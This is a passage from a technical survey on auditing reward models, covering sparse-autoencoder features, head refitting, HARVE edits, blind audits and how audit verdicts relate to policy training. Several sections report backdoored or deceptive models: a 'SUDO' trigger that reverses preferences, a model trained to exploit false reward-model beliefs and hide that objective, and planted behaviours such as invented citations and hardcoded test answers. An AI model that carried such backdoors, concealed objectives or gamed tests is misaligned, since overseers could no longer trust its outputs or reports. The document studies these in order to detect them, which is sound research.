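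The selected features did affect the reward model's preferences in one of the study's tests, where the model had a planted backdoor that reversed its preferences whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt. Suppressing the selected features restored the right order in 95.1% of the affected pairs, while suppressing random features restored it in 14.1%.

Nobody appears to have published a list of the features that a reward model represents but that don't affect its score. The parts needed to make one exist, including coefficients, activation ranges and automatic descriptions. For SARM, it would take little more than sorting the features and generating a few thousand descriptions. Most of these researchers wanted to explain or repair reward models, so they had reason to filter out features with no effect.

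### Why a missing feature does not show that a concept is absent

A dictionary contains the features that best reduce its training loss, so a concept can be present in the hidden states without having a feature. If a concept occurs in a share p of the training states and adds a vector of length m to each of them, giving it its own feature reduces the average squared error by roughly p · m². Suppose bulleted lists occur in 20% of responses and invented references in 0.01%. For the same m, a feature for lists reduces the error by 2,000 times as much as a feature for invented references. Invented references would have to move the hidden state about 45 times as far for their feature to reduce the error equally.

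The training text therefore largely determines what a search can find. Web text, for example, contains few answers with made-up references. Shi and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage by training first on general text and then on safety data. An auditor interested in citations could instead continue training on several thousand answers with reference lists, half of which include made-up entries. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) goes further by using reward to choose the training texts, but not in any other part of the training.

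A dictionary with dead features has less capacity than its size suggests. Zhang and colleagues note that they obtained fewer interpretable features than the dictionary has entries, partly because some features were dead and partly because their set of texts was limited. The auditor should report how many features were active at least, say, ten times.

Training can also split a concept into several narrower features. The 2024 study of the GPT-J model found separate features for different parts of a web address, and removing the five most influential ones did not account for the whole penalty. It also found a second feature for repeated text, whose direction had a cosine of 0.14 with the first. That is about nine standard deviations above the average for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. An auditor who removes only one part of a split concept will underestimate the concept's effect,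 so it is better to remove features with similar directions or descriptions as a group.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for court cases in general and another for US Supreme Court cases. Both should be active on a Supreme Court case. But training favors fewer active features, so the specific feature can come to include the general direction, and the general feature then stays off for Supreme Court cases. The general feature's description still sounds right, but removing the feature no longer removes the concept from some of the texts that matter most. To check for this, the auditor can label a set of texts for the general concept and look for a type of example on which the feature is consistently off.

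Late layers are also harder to reconstruct. In Sun and colleagues' test, reconstruction deteriorated sharply after layer 9 of 32, which they attribute to differences between the reward model and the base model that their dictionaries came from. Armstrong and colleagues could read correctness best at a depth equivalent to about layers 18 to 22 in this model, so borrowed dictionaries may be least reliable in the layers an auditor most wants to examine. Training dictionaries on the reward model itself doesn't always solve this. The 2024 researchers' dictionary for layer 20, the last one they tried, was trained that way and still left a large share of the variance unexplained. They suggested that hidden states in late layers may not be sums of a few features.

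An auditor can estimate how much a dictionary misses by testing it on known concepts. Suppose probes can read 50 varied concepts from the hidden states. For each concept, the auditor finds the single feature that best predicts it on half of the texts, then measures that feature's AUROC on the other half. If only 30 of the 50 concepts have a feature with an AUROC close to the probe's, the dictionary misses about 40% of concepts like these, and probably more of the rare ones. When a concept that ought to matter has no feature, the auditor should train a probe for it before concluding that it is absent from the hidden states.

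## Refitting the reward head to test whether a concept can be used

An auditor who concludes that invented references don't affect a reward model's score can test that conclusion by fitting a new reward head on the same frozen network. The score should then respond to invented references if the final hidden state carries the concept and the original head gave it no weight. If the hidden state doesn't carry the concept, no choice of head weights will help. In the first case the developer can fix the model by fitting a new head, which takes minutes, while in the second the network needs retraining, which takes much longer.

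### What a refit adds to a probe

If the auditor fits the new head only on contrastive pairs, the refit is just another probe. The Bradley–Terry loss for a new head w′ on one pair is −log σ(w′ · (h⁺ − h⁻)), which is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. A refit is more informative when the same weight vector must both penalise invented references and rank ordinary answers as well as the original head did.

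We can calculate how much these jobs conflict. Let δ be the average change in the final hidden state when a real reference becomes an invented one, and let Σ be the covariance of the differences between two ordinary answers to the same prompt. To create a penalty of m points, the change a in the head's weights must satisfy a · δ = −m. The change that disturbs ordinary score gaps least is

a = −m · Σ⁻¹δ / D², where D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

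It shifts those gaps by an amount with a standard deviation of m/D.

A probe can detect a concept that is too weakly encoded for the reward head to use. If hidden states are roughly normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not the reference is invented, the best linear probe has an AUROC of about Φ(D), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.89, about what Naboulsi's probe reached in a middle layer, gives D = 1.2. A one-point penalty then shifts ordinary score gaps by about 0.8 points, which is tolerable if two sampled answers typically differ by three points. With an AUROC of 0.60, D is only 0.25 and the shift is about four points, enough to overwhelm everything else in the score.

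### Last-layer retraining in image classifiers

The test comes from work on image classifiers that rely on the wrong cue. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used datasets such as Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can do well by relying mostly on the background.

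The researchers trained a network normally, discarded its last layer, froze the rest, and fitted a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of class and cue was equally common. The table shows accuracy as a percentage. The worst group is the combination of class and cue with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
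|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On all four datasets, worst-group accuracy was higher than Group DRO's or within about three points of it. Group DRO trains the whole network using group labels. Average accuracy fell because the misleading cue helps on most images.

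Another experiment produced both outcomes that an auditor wants to tell apart. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still read the harder picture accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, so the networks had represented it without using it. The new layer could not read cars or trucks well. But when the halves disagreed in just 1% of training images, it could read even those.

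In these experiments, the harder picture always predicted the label, so learning it could help the network classify examples. Learning a concept that raters ignored may not help a reward model predict their ratings, although the model may already have learned the concept in pretraining.

Refitting only the last layer can also fall well short of training the whole network. Image classifiers often rely on texture more than shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on images without their normal texture, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

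### Running the test on a reward model

1. Run the frozen network once on every text and save the final hidden state, after the last normalisation.
2. Build contrastive pairs for the concept, labelling the answer with the real reference as preferred, and hold back whole topics for testing.
3. Add ordinary preference pairs and fit the new head by minimising the average of −log σ(w′ · (h⁺ − h⁻)) plus λ‖w′ − w‖², where w is the old head. This objective has a single minimum, so an unlucky starting point cannot explain a failure.
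4. Choose λ, and the share of pairs that turn on the concept, on a validation set.
5. On the held-back topics, measure the score change from invented references minus the change from placebo edits. Then measure accuracy on a general benchmark such as RM-Bench.
6. Repeat the fit with randomly swapped labels on the concept pairs, and again with a concept that the final hidden state is known to carry.

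The auditor should decide in advance what counts as success, for example a score penalty of at least 0.5 points on new topics with a loss of no more than one point of benchmark accuracy. Overfitting is a serious risk when fitting 4,096 weights to a few hundred pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues had a similar shortage of data, so they used regularization that sets many weights to zero and averaged ten fits on different balanced subsets. SARM gives each feature its own weight, which an auditor could edit directly.

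Nobody appears to have published this full test for a concept that doesn't affect a reward model's score. The closest work edits reward heads to remove cues that affect the score too much.

### HARVE

HARVE, by Liu and colleagues, changes only the reward head, without further training. They tested it with RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 matched pairs in 13 subcategories. Each pair has a sound response and one with a specific flaw. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound responses, GPT-5-mini added the flaws, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark for instruction following.

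For each of eight reward models, the method has four steps:

1. Use a training set of 157 pairs to find the three or four legal subcategories where the model does worst.
2. In each one, keep only the pairs in which the model prefers the flawed response, about nine out of twenty on average. Subtract the sound response's hidden state from the flawed one's, average the differences, and scale the result to length one.
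3. Compute P, the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by these directions.
4. Replace the head w with w′ = w − αPw, and choose the strength α for each model from validation results.

The table shows how often each model gave the sound response the higher score, in per cent.

| Reward model | α | Targeted, before | Targeted, after | Other, before | Other, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
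| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on targeted subcategories, but the rows of their table average 24.0. They also write that the other subcategories improved for all eight models, but in the table GRM lost 0.4 points on them, Skywork-Llama-3.1 lost 1.6 and InternLM2 20B lost 1.9. Some losses in individual categories were larger. Skywork-Llama-3.1 and InternLM2 20B each lost 4.7 points on polished responses with errors. GRM's accuracy on the hard mathematics questions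 in RM-Bench fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, though its average over all the hard questions rose.

The gains on targeted subcategories are large, and they come from new pairs, so the final hidden states must contain information that separates many of the flawed responses from the sound ones. But the edit does not show that a head can start using a concept it used to ignore. For any direction v that the method targets,

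v · w′ = (1 − α)(v · w)

If the old head gives the direction no weight, v · w is zero and stays zero at any strength. HARVE can only change the weight of a direction that already affects the score, and its selection step picks only directions that raise the score.

At α = 1, the direction would no longer affect the score. All eight chosen strengths are above 1, so every edited head penalises directions that the original head rewarded. RM-Mistral's strength of 2.50 makes the new penalty 1.5 times as large as the old reward. To make the score fall for a concept that doesn't affect it, a developer has to add something to the head instead, such as the vector a from the calculation above.

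One subcategory of RewardHackBench covers fabricated US case law. Six of the eight unedited models preferred the sound answer in at least 84% of its test pairs, but GRM did so in only 44% and the smallest Skywork model in 34%. HARVE targeted fabricated cases, along with other flaws, in these two models, and their accuracy on the wider category of fake or unsupported authority rose from 55% to 73% and from 57% to 81%. But in the example that Liu and colleagues print, the sound answer cites no authority and the flawed one adds citations. The answers with fabricated cases were also about 36 to 44 tokens longer in the training pairs for these two models. The edited heads may therefore penalise length, or any case citation, real or invented. Testing them on pairs that swap a real case for an invented one would settle this.

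Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the same 157 pairs mixed with general ones, and HARVE did better than this fine-tuning on the targeted subcategories. But the fine-tuning kept the head frozen and changed the rest of the network, so the result doesn't show whether refitting the head would work. Nobody has compared HARVE with a head refitted on the same pairs.

HARVE was also evaluated only on the reward model, without training a policy. *BiasReducer*, a later head edit with the same first author, was tested in policy training. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy was trained on RM-Mistral's original scores, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited head, the average grew only to 285 words, and an independent language model rated the answers slightly higher (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). Editing the head can therefore change what a policy learns. But *BiasReducer*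 also scales its edit by the head's existing response to an attribute, so it cannot make the head use a concept it ignores.

### Judgements that the single score leaves out

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* gives stronger evidence that a new head can add something. Its developers trained two Qwen3 models as ordinary reward models on 95,017 preference pairs, then froze them. Two stronger language models rated the responses in 9,400 pairs from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. The developers fitted one linear head to each kind of rating and averaged the five heads' outputs to get the new score. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, in per cent.

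| Version | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model's score | 61.25 | 62.46 |
| Five new heads | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| One new head, fitted to the average rating | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Five new heads, final layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |
| Five new heads on the model before reward training | 64.68 | 66.00 |

The frozen networks contained enough information to rank responses better than their own heads did. A single head fitted to the average rating achieved most of the gain, so splitting the judgement into five parts made little difference. The new ratings probably mattered more, since they came from stronger models and described each response in more detail than a preference label does. Even heads fitted on the language model before reward training beat the finished reward model's own score, which suggests that much of the information came from pretraining.

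The new heads also received more input than an ordinary reward head. They used the average state over the answer's tokens as well as the state at the end of the answer, and the full version combined six layers. No version used only the last token of the final layer, so the results don't show how much of the gain a new head would achieve with the same input as the original.

Edited responses were used to test what each head had learned. A language model damaged 200 good responses in one respect at a time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. Each head's score fell most for the kind of damage it was meant to detect. Damaging accuracy lowered the accuracy head's score in 176 of 200 cases, but by an average of only 0.153 points, which lowers the combined score by 0.03. Damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.929 and the compliance score by 0.858, so those two heads overlap heavily.

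*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, by Li and colleagues, gives less direct evidence, because it leaves the head alone. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, and the method pulls the scores of answers with similar hidden states towards each other:

r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹ r

Here r lists the original scores and L is a matrix built from the similarities. For two answers with similarity k, the score gap shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2λk.

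Besides the gain of 6.3 points on Arena-Hard, the adjusted scores raised a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of open-ended answers, by up to 8.27 points. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, the largest gain was 0.22. Similarities based on the scores gave almost no benefit, and those based on the policy's hidden states gave a moderate one. The method reversed the order of only about 6% of pairs, and part of its benefit may come from reducing noise. It doesn't identify any concept that the score omits.

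### Finding out what the new head has learned

A new head can fit its training pairs for the wrong reason. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, fitted linear heads to frozen models that read images and text. They trained one head to prefer captions written by people over a model's captions for the same images. This head scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. When it chose among 16 captions for each image, it picked captions that mentioned objects not in the image more often than random choice did. They concluded that the head had learned to tell human writing from model writing.

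An auditor could easily make the same mistake by taking real references from published articles and invented ones from a language model. The new head might then penalise the language model's writing style, and it would still pass a test on new topics if the test pairs came from the same two sources. Apart from the reference, both versions of each answer should therefore have the same author.

A general benchmark can't show what the head has learned. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two heads on captions in which they had altered details such as colours and numbers. The first was trained on edits that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect, and the second on edits that CLIP missed. The heads scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the main categories of one benchmark, but 78.4% and 72.0% at detecting hallucinations on another. The benchmark in step 5 can help find damage, but the auditor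 needs separate edits to find out what the head responds to.

Matching the two responses in each pair doesn't remove every side effect either. About two-thirds of the pairs in this study had captions of equal length, yet the head of a 2-billion-parameter model tended to score longer captions lower (correlation −0.57), and the head of an 8-billion-parameter model tended to score them higher (0.44). Pairs of equal length don't determine how the head should weight length. The penalty λ‖w′ − w‖² helps with this because it keeps the old weight in any direction along which the paired hidden states never differ. The training also compared captions of different images, whose lengths did differ. An auditor can avoid this second problem by comparing responses only within pairs.

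The test set should include invented references that a policy produced by itself, because a refit that works only on planted errors would be of little use in policy training. The heads trained on altered captions ranked an original above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But when they were used to select among a policy's own captions, the selected captions mentioned absent objects about as often as the policy's default captions did. A head trained on 3,462 pairs of the policies' own correct and incorrect outputs reduced the rate of these mentions by 5.1 points, but its accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 67.9% to 61.5%.

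### What a failed refit means

The meaning of a failed refit depends on where probes can read the concept.

| Where probes can read the concept | Likely reason for the failure | What the developer can try |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the final layer, with a linear probe | The concept is too faint to use without disturbing other rankings, or there are too few pairs | More pairs or a smaller penalty |
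| Same place, but only with a nonlinear probe | No linear head can use this form of the concept | A small nonlinear head |
| Only in earlier layers or at other tokens | The information doesn't reach the reward head | A head that reads those states, or further training of the later layers |
| Nowhere | The concept is absent, as far as the probes can tell | A different starting model or a tool that looks up references |

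If the concept is readable only in earlier layers, the reward model still represents it, so the verdict remains "disregarded". However, changing the weights of the existing head can't fix the problem. The auditor can test whether reading the concept from elsewhere would fix it by attaching trial heads, first to the citation's own tokens in the final layer and then to earlier layers.

A reward head can score substantially better when it reads an earlier layer. In a 4-billion-parameter model, Li, Fan and colleagues' head reached 63.3% on the benchmark's main categories when it read a layer six below the top, compared with 57.5% at the last layer. In the other models, the best layer was four or twelve below the top. However, these models had been trained to produce text, and reward training may move more information about quality into the last layer. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, using only the final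 layer lowered the score by 0.8 points in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one. Those figures concern general quality, and a narrow concept, such as whether a particular paper exists, could still be lost before the last layer.

Training the later layers might repair the model, but success doesn't show that the model already represented the concept, because an unfrozen network can learn new concepts from the preference pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a new head for a 2-billion-parameter model on 15,000 ordinary preference pairs. The model reached 54.4% with the rest of the network frozen and 61.3% when they trained the network as well. The auditor should therefore finish the probes and the frozen refit before anyone retrains the network.

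## Checking whether the audit's verdicts are right

An audit produces a list of disregarded concepts, and may also produce a list of absent ones, but both are hard to check. If an auditor reports that bulleted lists raise the score, anyone can test this by adding bullets to an answer and comparing the scores. But no single example can confirm that invented references never lower the score, and nobody has a true list of the concepts that any reward model ignores to compare the audit against. Barez and colleagues count evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems of interpretability as a whole.

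### A thousand cases without an exception

Suppose an auditor inserts an invented reference into 1,000 answers, and no score falls by more than the placebo edits could explain. If the model penalises the reference in a share p of such answers, the chance of finding no penalty in the sample is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p = 0.003. So at 95% confidence, the model could still penalise the reference in up to 0.3% of such answers. For n answers, the limit is roughly 3/n.

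A rate of 0.3% can matter, because a training run that scores 200,000 responses would include about 600 exceptions. If the exceptions raise the score, training also makes them more common. If the reward model picks the best of 64 responses and the exceptional ones always score highest, their share rises from 0.3% of the responses to 17% of the picks.

The auditor needs 30,000 answers to bring the limit down to 0.01%. The limit applies only to the kinds of text that the auditor sampled, so 1,000 medical answers put no limit on what happens in legal memos.

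### How half the findings can be wrong

Suppose an auditor tests 300 concepts, 30 of which never affect the reward model's score. The audit correctly flags 80% of those 30 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 270.

| | Truly disregarded | Not disregarded |
|---|---|---|
| Audit says "disregarded" | 24 | 27 |
| Audit says otherwise | 6 | 243 |

Only 24 of the 51 findings (47%) are right. Catching every disregarded concept would raise that share only to 53%, because the 27 false findings would remain. Cutting the false-flag rate from 10% to 2% would instead raise it to 82%.

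The auditor could also require two methods to agree. If each method has the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will flag about 19 of the 30 disregarded concepts and 3 of the others, so 88% of the findings will be right. But text edits and activation swaps that use the same contrastive pairs will often make the same mistake, for example when an edit has a side effect that cancels the concept's effect. The second method should use new pairs, ideally from a different source.

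An equivalence test limits only sampling errors, and bad edits or untested contexts may cause more of the mistakes. If the auditor knew the audit's error rates, they could estimate what share of concepts never affect the score. Suppose the audit flags 80% of the concepts that never affect the score and 10% of those that do. If it flags 17% of all concepts, the estimated share is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%. The auditor can measure these error rates only on concepts already known to affect the score or not.

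### Planting a blind spot on purpose

One way to get such cases is to build them. A team of builders trains matched reward models from the same language model, on the same responses, with the same settings. Only the labels differ. The builders generate them with the formula

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B − m(c_A − c_B))

where s is a quality score for the response with its references removed, c is 1 if the response contains an invented reference and 0 if not, and m is the penalty. With m = 1, the labels depend on whether references are real. With m = 0, they don't, although the concept still varies between the responses. In a third version, both responses in every pair have the same value of c. The auditors receive the models without knowing which is which.

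The training labels don't settle whether a concept affects the reward model's score. A reward model can inherit preferences from the language model it started from, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) states, so a model trained with m = 0 might still penalise invented references. The builders have to check each model with many more contrastive pairs than the auditors will get, and drop any case too close to the margin to call. They also need a probe to confirm that the model represents the concept.

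A single pair of models would provide little information about error rates. With about 100 truly disregarded cases, the builders could estimate a detection rate of 80% to within 8 percentage points. One set of labels can depend on several concepts, so they don't need 100 models. Ten models with 20 concepts each would give about 100 cases of each kind if a coin toss decided whether the labels depend on each concept. Cases within one model aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

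Nobody appears to have published a blind audit of reward models like this, but *Alignment Tampering* (2026) provides part of what one would need. It examines a reward model that had learned to favour the keyword "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote responses with and without the keyword to 1,000 prompts that the reward model had not seen in training. The responses with the keyword averaged 5.84, compared with 5.23 for those without it, and scored higher in 76.9% of the pairs. An audit that concluded this model ignores the keyword would be wrong. A blind test would also need models that do ignore the keyword, and auditors who don't know what to look for.

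### The blind audit of March 2025

The obvious template for this check is an exercise that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective and had teams look for it. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score higher when they contain chocolate, and then trained it further to conceal this. The objective was to exploit these supposed preferences.

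The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

A blind test of reward models would have the same problem. An auditor who has the preference pairs can find out what the labels depended on without opening the model, as Movva and colleagues did with seven datasets. Training data can also reveal flaws in individual labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on a validation set. These estimates detected length-biased labels with an AUC of 0.8 and labels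 that favoured flattery with an AUC of 0.711, while other detectors based on a simple threshold reached about 0.6. Some teams should therefore get the data and others only the model, so that people can tell how much the interpretability tools contributed.

*Diff Mining* later recovered some of the planted beliefs by comparing the model's next-word scores before and after the training that planted them. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the beliefs. When the comparison used Spanish or multilingual text, colour words stood out, matching a false belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. The choice of text can therefore determine which planted beliefs an auditor finds, even with the right method.

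### What *AuditBench* measures

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety when a user asks for sources. The agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

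With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The most helpful addition was a tool that used another language model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases but gave little benefit overall. For one type of model with a bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8, while three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

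The agent also had trouble using good evidence. In models that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An auditor of reward models could likewise have the right feature on the list and not know what to test next.

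These results only partly apply to reward models. The three most successful tools all make the audited model write text, which a reward model that outputs only a score can't do. Also, because one right guess in ten counts as success, the benchmark measures how often an audit finds a planted behaviour but not how often its findings are false. The rate of false findings mattered more in the example with 300 concepts.

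False findings can be common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a language model acting as a blind auditor read 50 answers at a time and either described the hidden quirk it suspected or concluded there was none. Some of the answers came from an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. When the Llama model was told not to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly found nothing in only 8% of trials. With two other prompts, it did so in about half. Its false findings were often vague, such as a goal of increasing user engagement, which would fit almost any model. A blind test therefore has to include models with no planted quirk and require findings specific enough to be shown wrong.

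### Why planted cases may be easier

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they planted behaviours through narrow training, which earlier work found to change a small and readable part of a model's hidden states. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Success within the benchmark also depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against disclosure.

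People who build planted cases for reward models will tend to choose concepts they can edit cleanly and probe reliably, such as "contains an invented reference". "Gives a misleading impression of how strong the evidence is" would be a much better test of whether an audit can find what matters, but the builders would struggle to confirm their own answer. Error rates from planted cases are therefore likely to be too low for concepts that are hard to edit and probe.

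Ordinary reward models should in one respect be easier to audit than the language models in these exercises, because only the language models had extra training to conceal what was in them. An audit method that fails on a deliberately concealed objective could therefore still work on an ordinary reward model.

### Planting an absent concept

Builders can keep a concept from affecting a reward model's score by choosing the labels, but they can't easily produce a model that lacks the concept. Leaving invented references out of the preference pairs doesn't remove what the starting language model learned in pretraining about which papers exist, and further training and linear erasure don't reliably remove it either.

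The builders could pretrain a small model on text that never mentions the concept. They would then control what the model has read, but it would be far weaker than the reward models that developers use, and it might still infer the concept from related ones.

An easier approach is to mix invented papers with real ones that appeared after the language model's training data ends. The model has no information about which of them exist, so the right verdict for this set is "absent". If a probe tells the two groups apart anyway, it must be using some other cue, perhaps that the invented titles sound more generic. The same cue could have produced the probe's success on older papers.

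### A feature with a misleading name

An audit can also name the wrong concept even when its numbers are right. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* documents a case from August 2026. The researchers used 2,000 solutions to reasoning problems from reinforcement learning runs, half with high rewards and half with low ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a Llama model's hidden states for these solutions, then checked whether the features separated the two halves.

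They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the features. They then kept only the features that separated the groups individually and plotted them with UMAP, a method for showing high-dimensional data in a plane. The score rose to 0.79. This increase alone does not show that the features represent "good reasoning".

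Simple classifiers that saw only the text could also separate the groups. The table gives their AUC in cross-validation.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of words and phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits and answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the others. The paper concludes that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The controls show that the groups differ in ways unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. They give weaker evidence about completeness, because removing the formatting hardly lowered the AUC, and the figure of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20. Other differences in vocabulary probably contribute.

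Much of the 0.79 came from choosing the features and testing them on the same solutions. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that passed the selection threshold, and its 50 most different features gave a silhouette of 0.02. That autoencoder had seen neither the rewards nor this type of solution, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The authors leave a version trained on unfiltered solutions to future work.

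Suppose an auditor finds that features labeled "good reasoning" have no effect on a reward model's score. The auditor would report that the model ignores the quality of reasoning, but if the features actually respond to boxed answers, the model may only ignore those. A few dozen edits could catch the error. The auditor removes the final line, which contains the boxed answer, from correct solutions, and separately adds a mistake to complete ones. If the features respond to the first edit and not the second, the auditor should relabel them.

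### The same audit, opposite results

Even a correct verdict about a reward model may not tell a developer what will happen when they train a policy on it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who removes one bias from a reward model, such as a preference for length, and then checks the edited model on a fixed set of prompts and responses. They prove that there are four situations in which every such check gives the same result, but training the policy leads to four different outcomes.

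They assume that training reaches the policy given by a standard formula:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. A small β means strong optimisation. Each response has a length L, a confidence C and a true quality Q. The original score is L + C + Q, and the edited score is C + Q. In the audit data, L, C and Q are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

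The four situations differ only in the starting policy. Its responses have the same means and variances as the audit data, but length (L) may correlate with confidence (ρ_LC) and with quality (ρ_LQ). If the quantities are normally distributed, training shifts the mean of each one by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing length from the score therefore changes average confidence by −ρ_LC/β and average quality by −ρ_LQ/β. The table uses β = 1, and where the proof only limits a correlation to a range, it uses 0.2.

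| ρ_LC | ρ_LQ | Effect of the edit on confidence | Effect of the edit on quality | Name in the paper | Average length after training on the edited score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Bias substitution | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection | 0.5 |

In the first row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, so an edit that stops training from rewarding length improves the policy. In the last row, its longer answers tend to be better, so the same edit makes the policy worse. Confidence falls in this proof, which still counts as "bias substitution" because the definition includes a change in either direction, although the name suggests a rise.

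Lamparth and colleagues state the theorem for checks that use scores and measured features, but it also applies to an auditor who reads the model's internals, because all four situations can share one network. An auditor who read every weight and hidden state would find the same thing in all four. In this example the auditor even knows the exact formula for the score, and still can't predict the outcome without knowing the starting policy.

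The verdict "disregarded" is correct in the strictest sense in all four rows, because the edited score doesn't depend on length for any input. But the last column, which applies the same formula to length, shows that average length can still fall by 0.5 or rise by 0.7 when a policy trains on such a score. The theorem therefore limits what an auditor can predict from even a correct verdict.

The formula for π also affects the choice of margin, because a margin that is small in points may still allow a large change in the policy. Suppose a concept passes an equivalence test with a true effect of 0.2 points. If β = 0.1 and training reaches the formula's optimum, responses with the concept become e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to otherwise equal responses without it. Doubling every score has the same effect on π as halving β, although it leaves every ranking unchanged.

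### Using the starting policy to predict the change

An auditor can avoid the theorem by taking the audit responses from the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what to measure. Let g be 1 if a response has some property and 0 otherwise. In the notation above, training changes the property's frequency by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

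with both terms computed over the starting policy's responses to a prompt. When optimisation is weak, this is approximately

p(1 − p) · (average score with the property − average score without it) / β

where p is the property's starting frequency.

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers contain an invented reference, and swapping real references for invented ones doesn't change the reward model's score. The answers with invented references also tend to be more detailed, and they score 0.5 points higher on average. With β = 5, training raises their share by about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.016, from 20% to 21.6%, even though the invented references themselves don't affect the score.

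Shapira and colleagues report that the measured difference in scores predicted the direction of change in their experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They also warn that a few rare responses with extremely high scores can reverse that direction when optimisation is strong.

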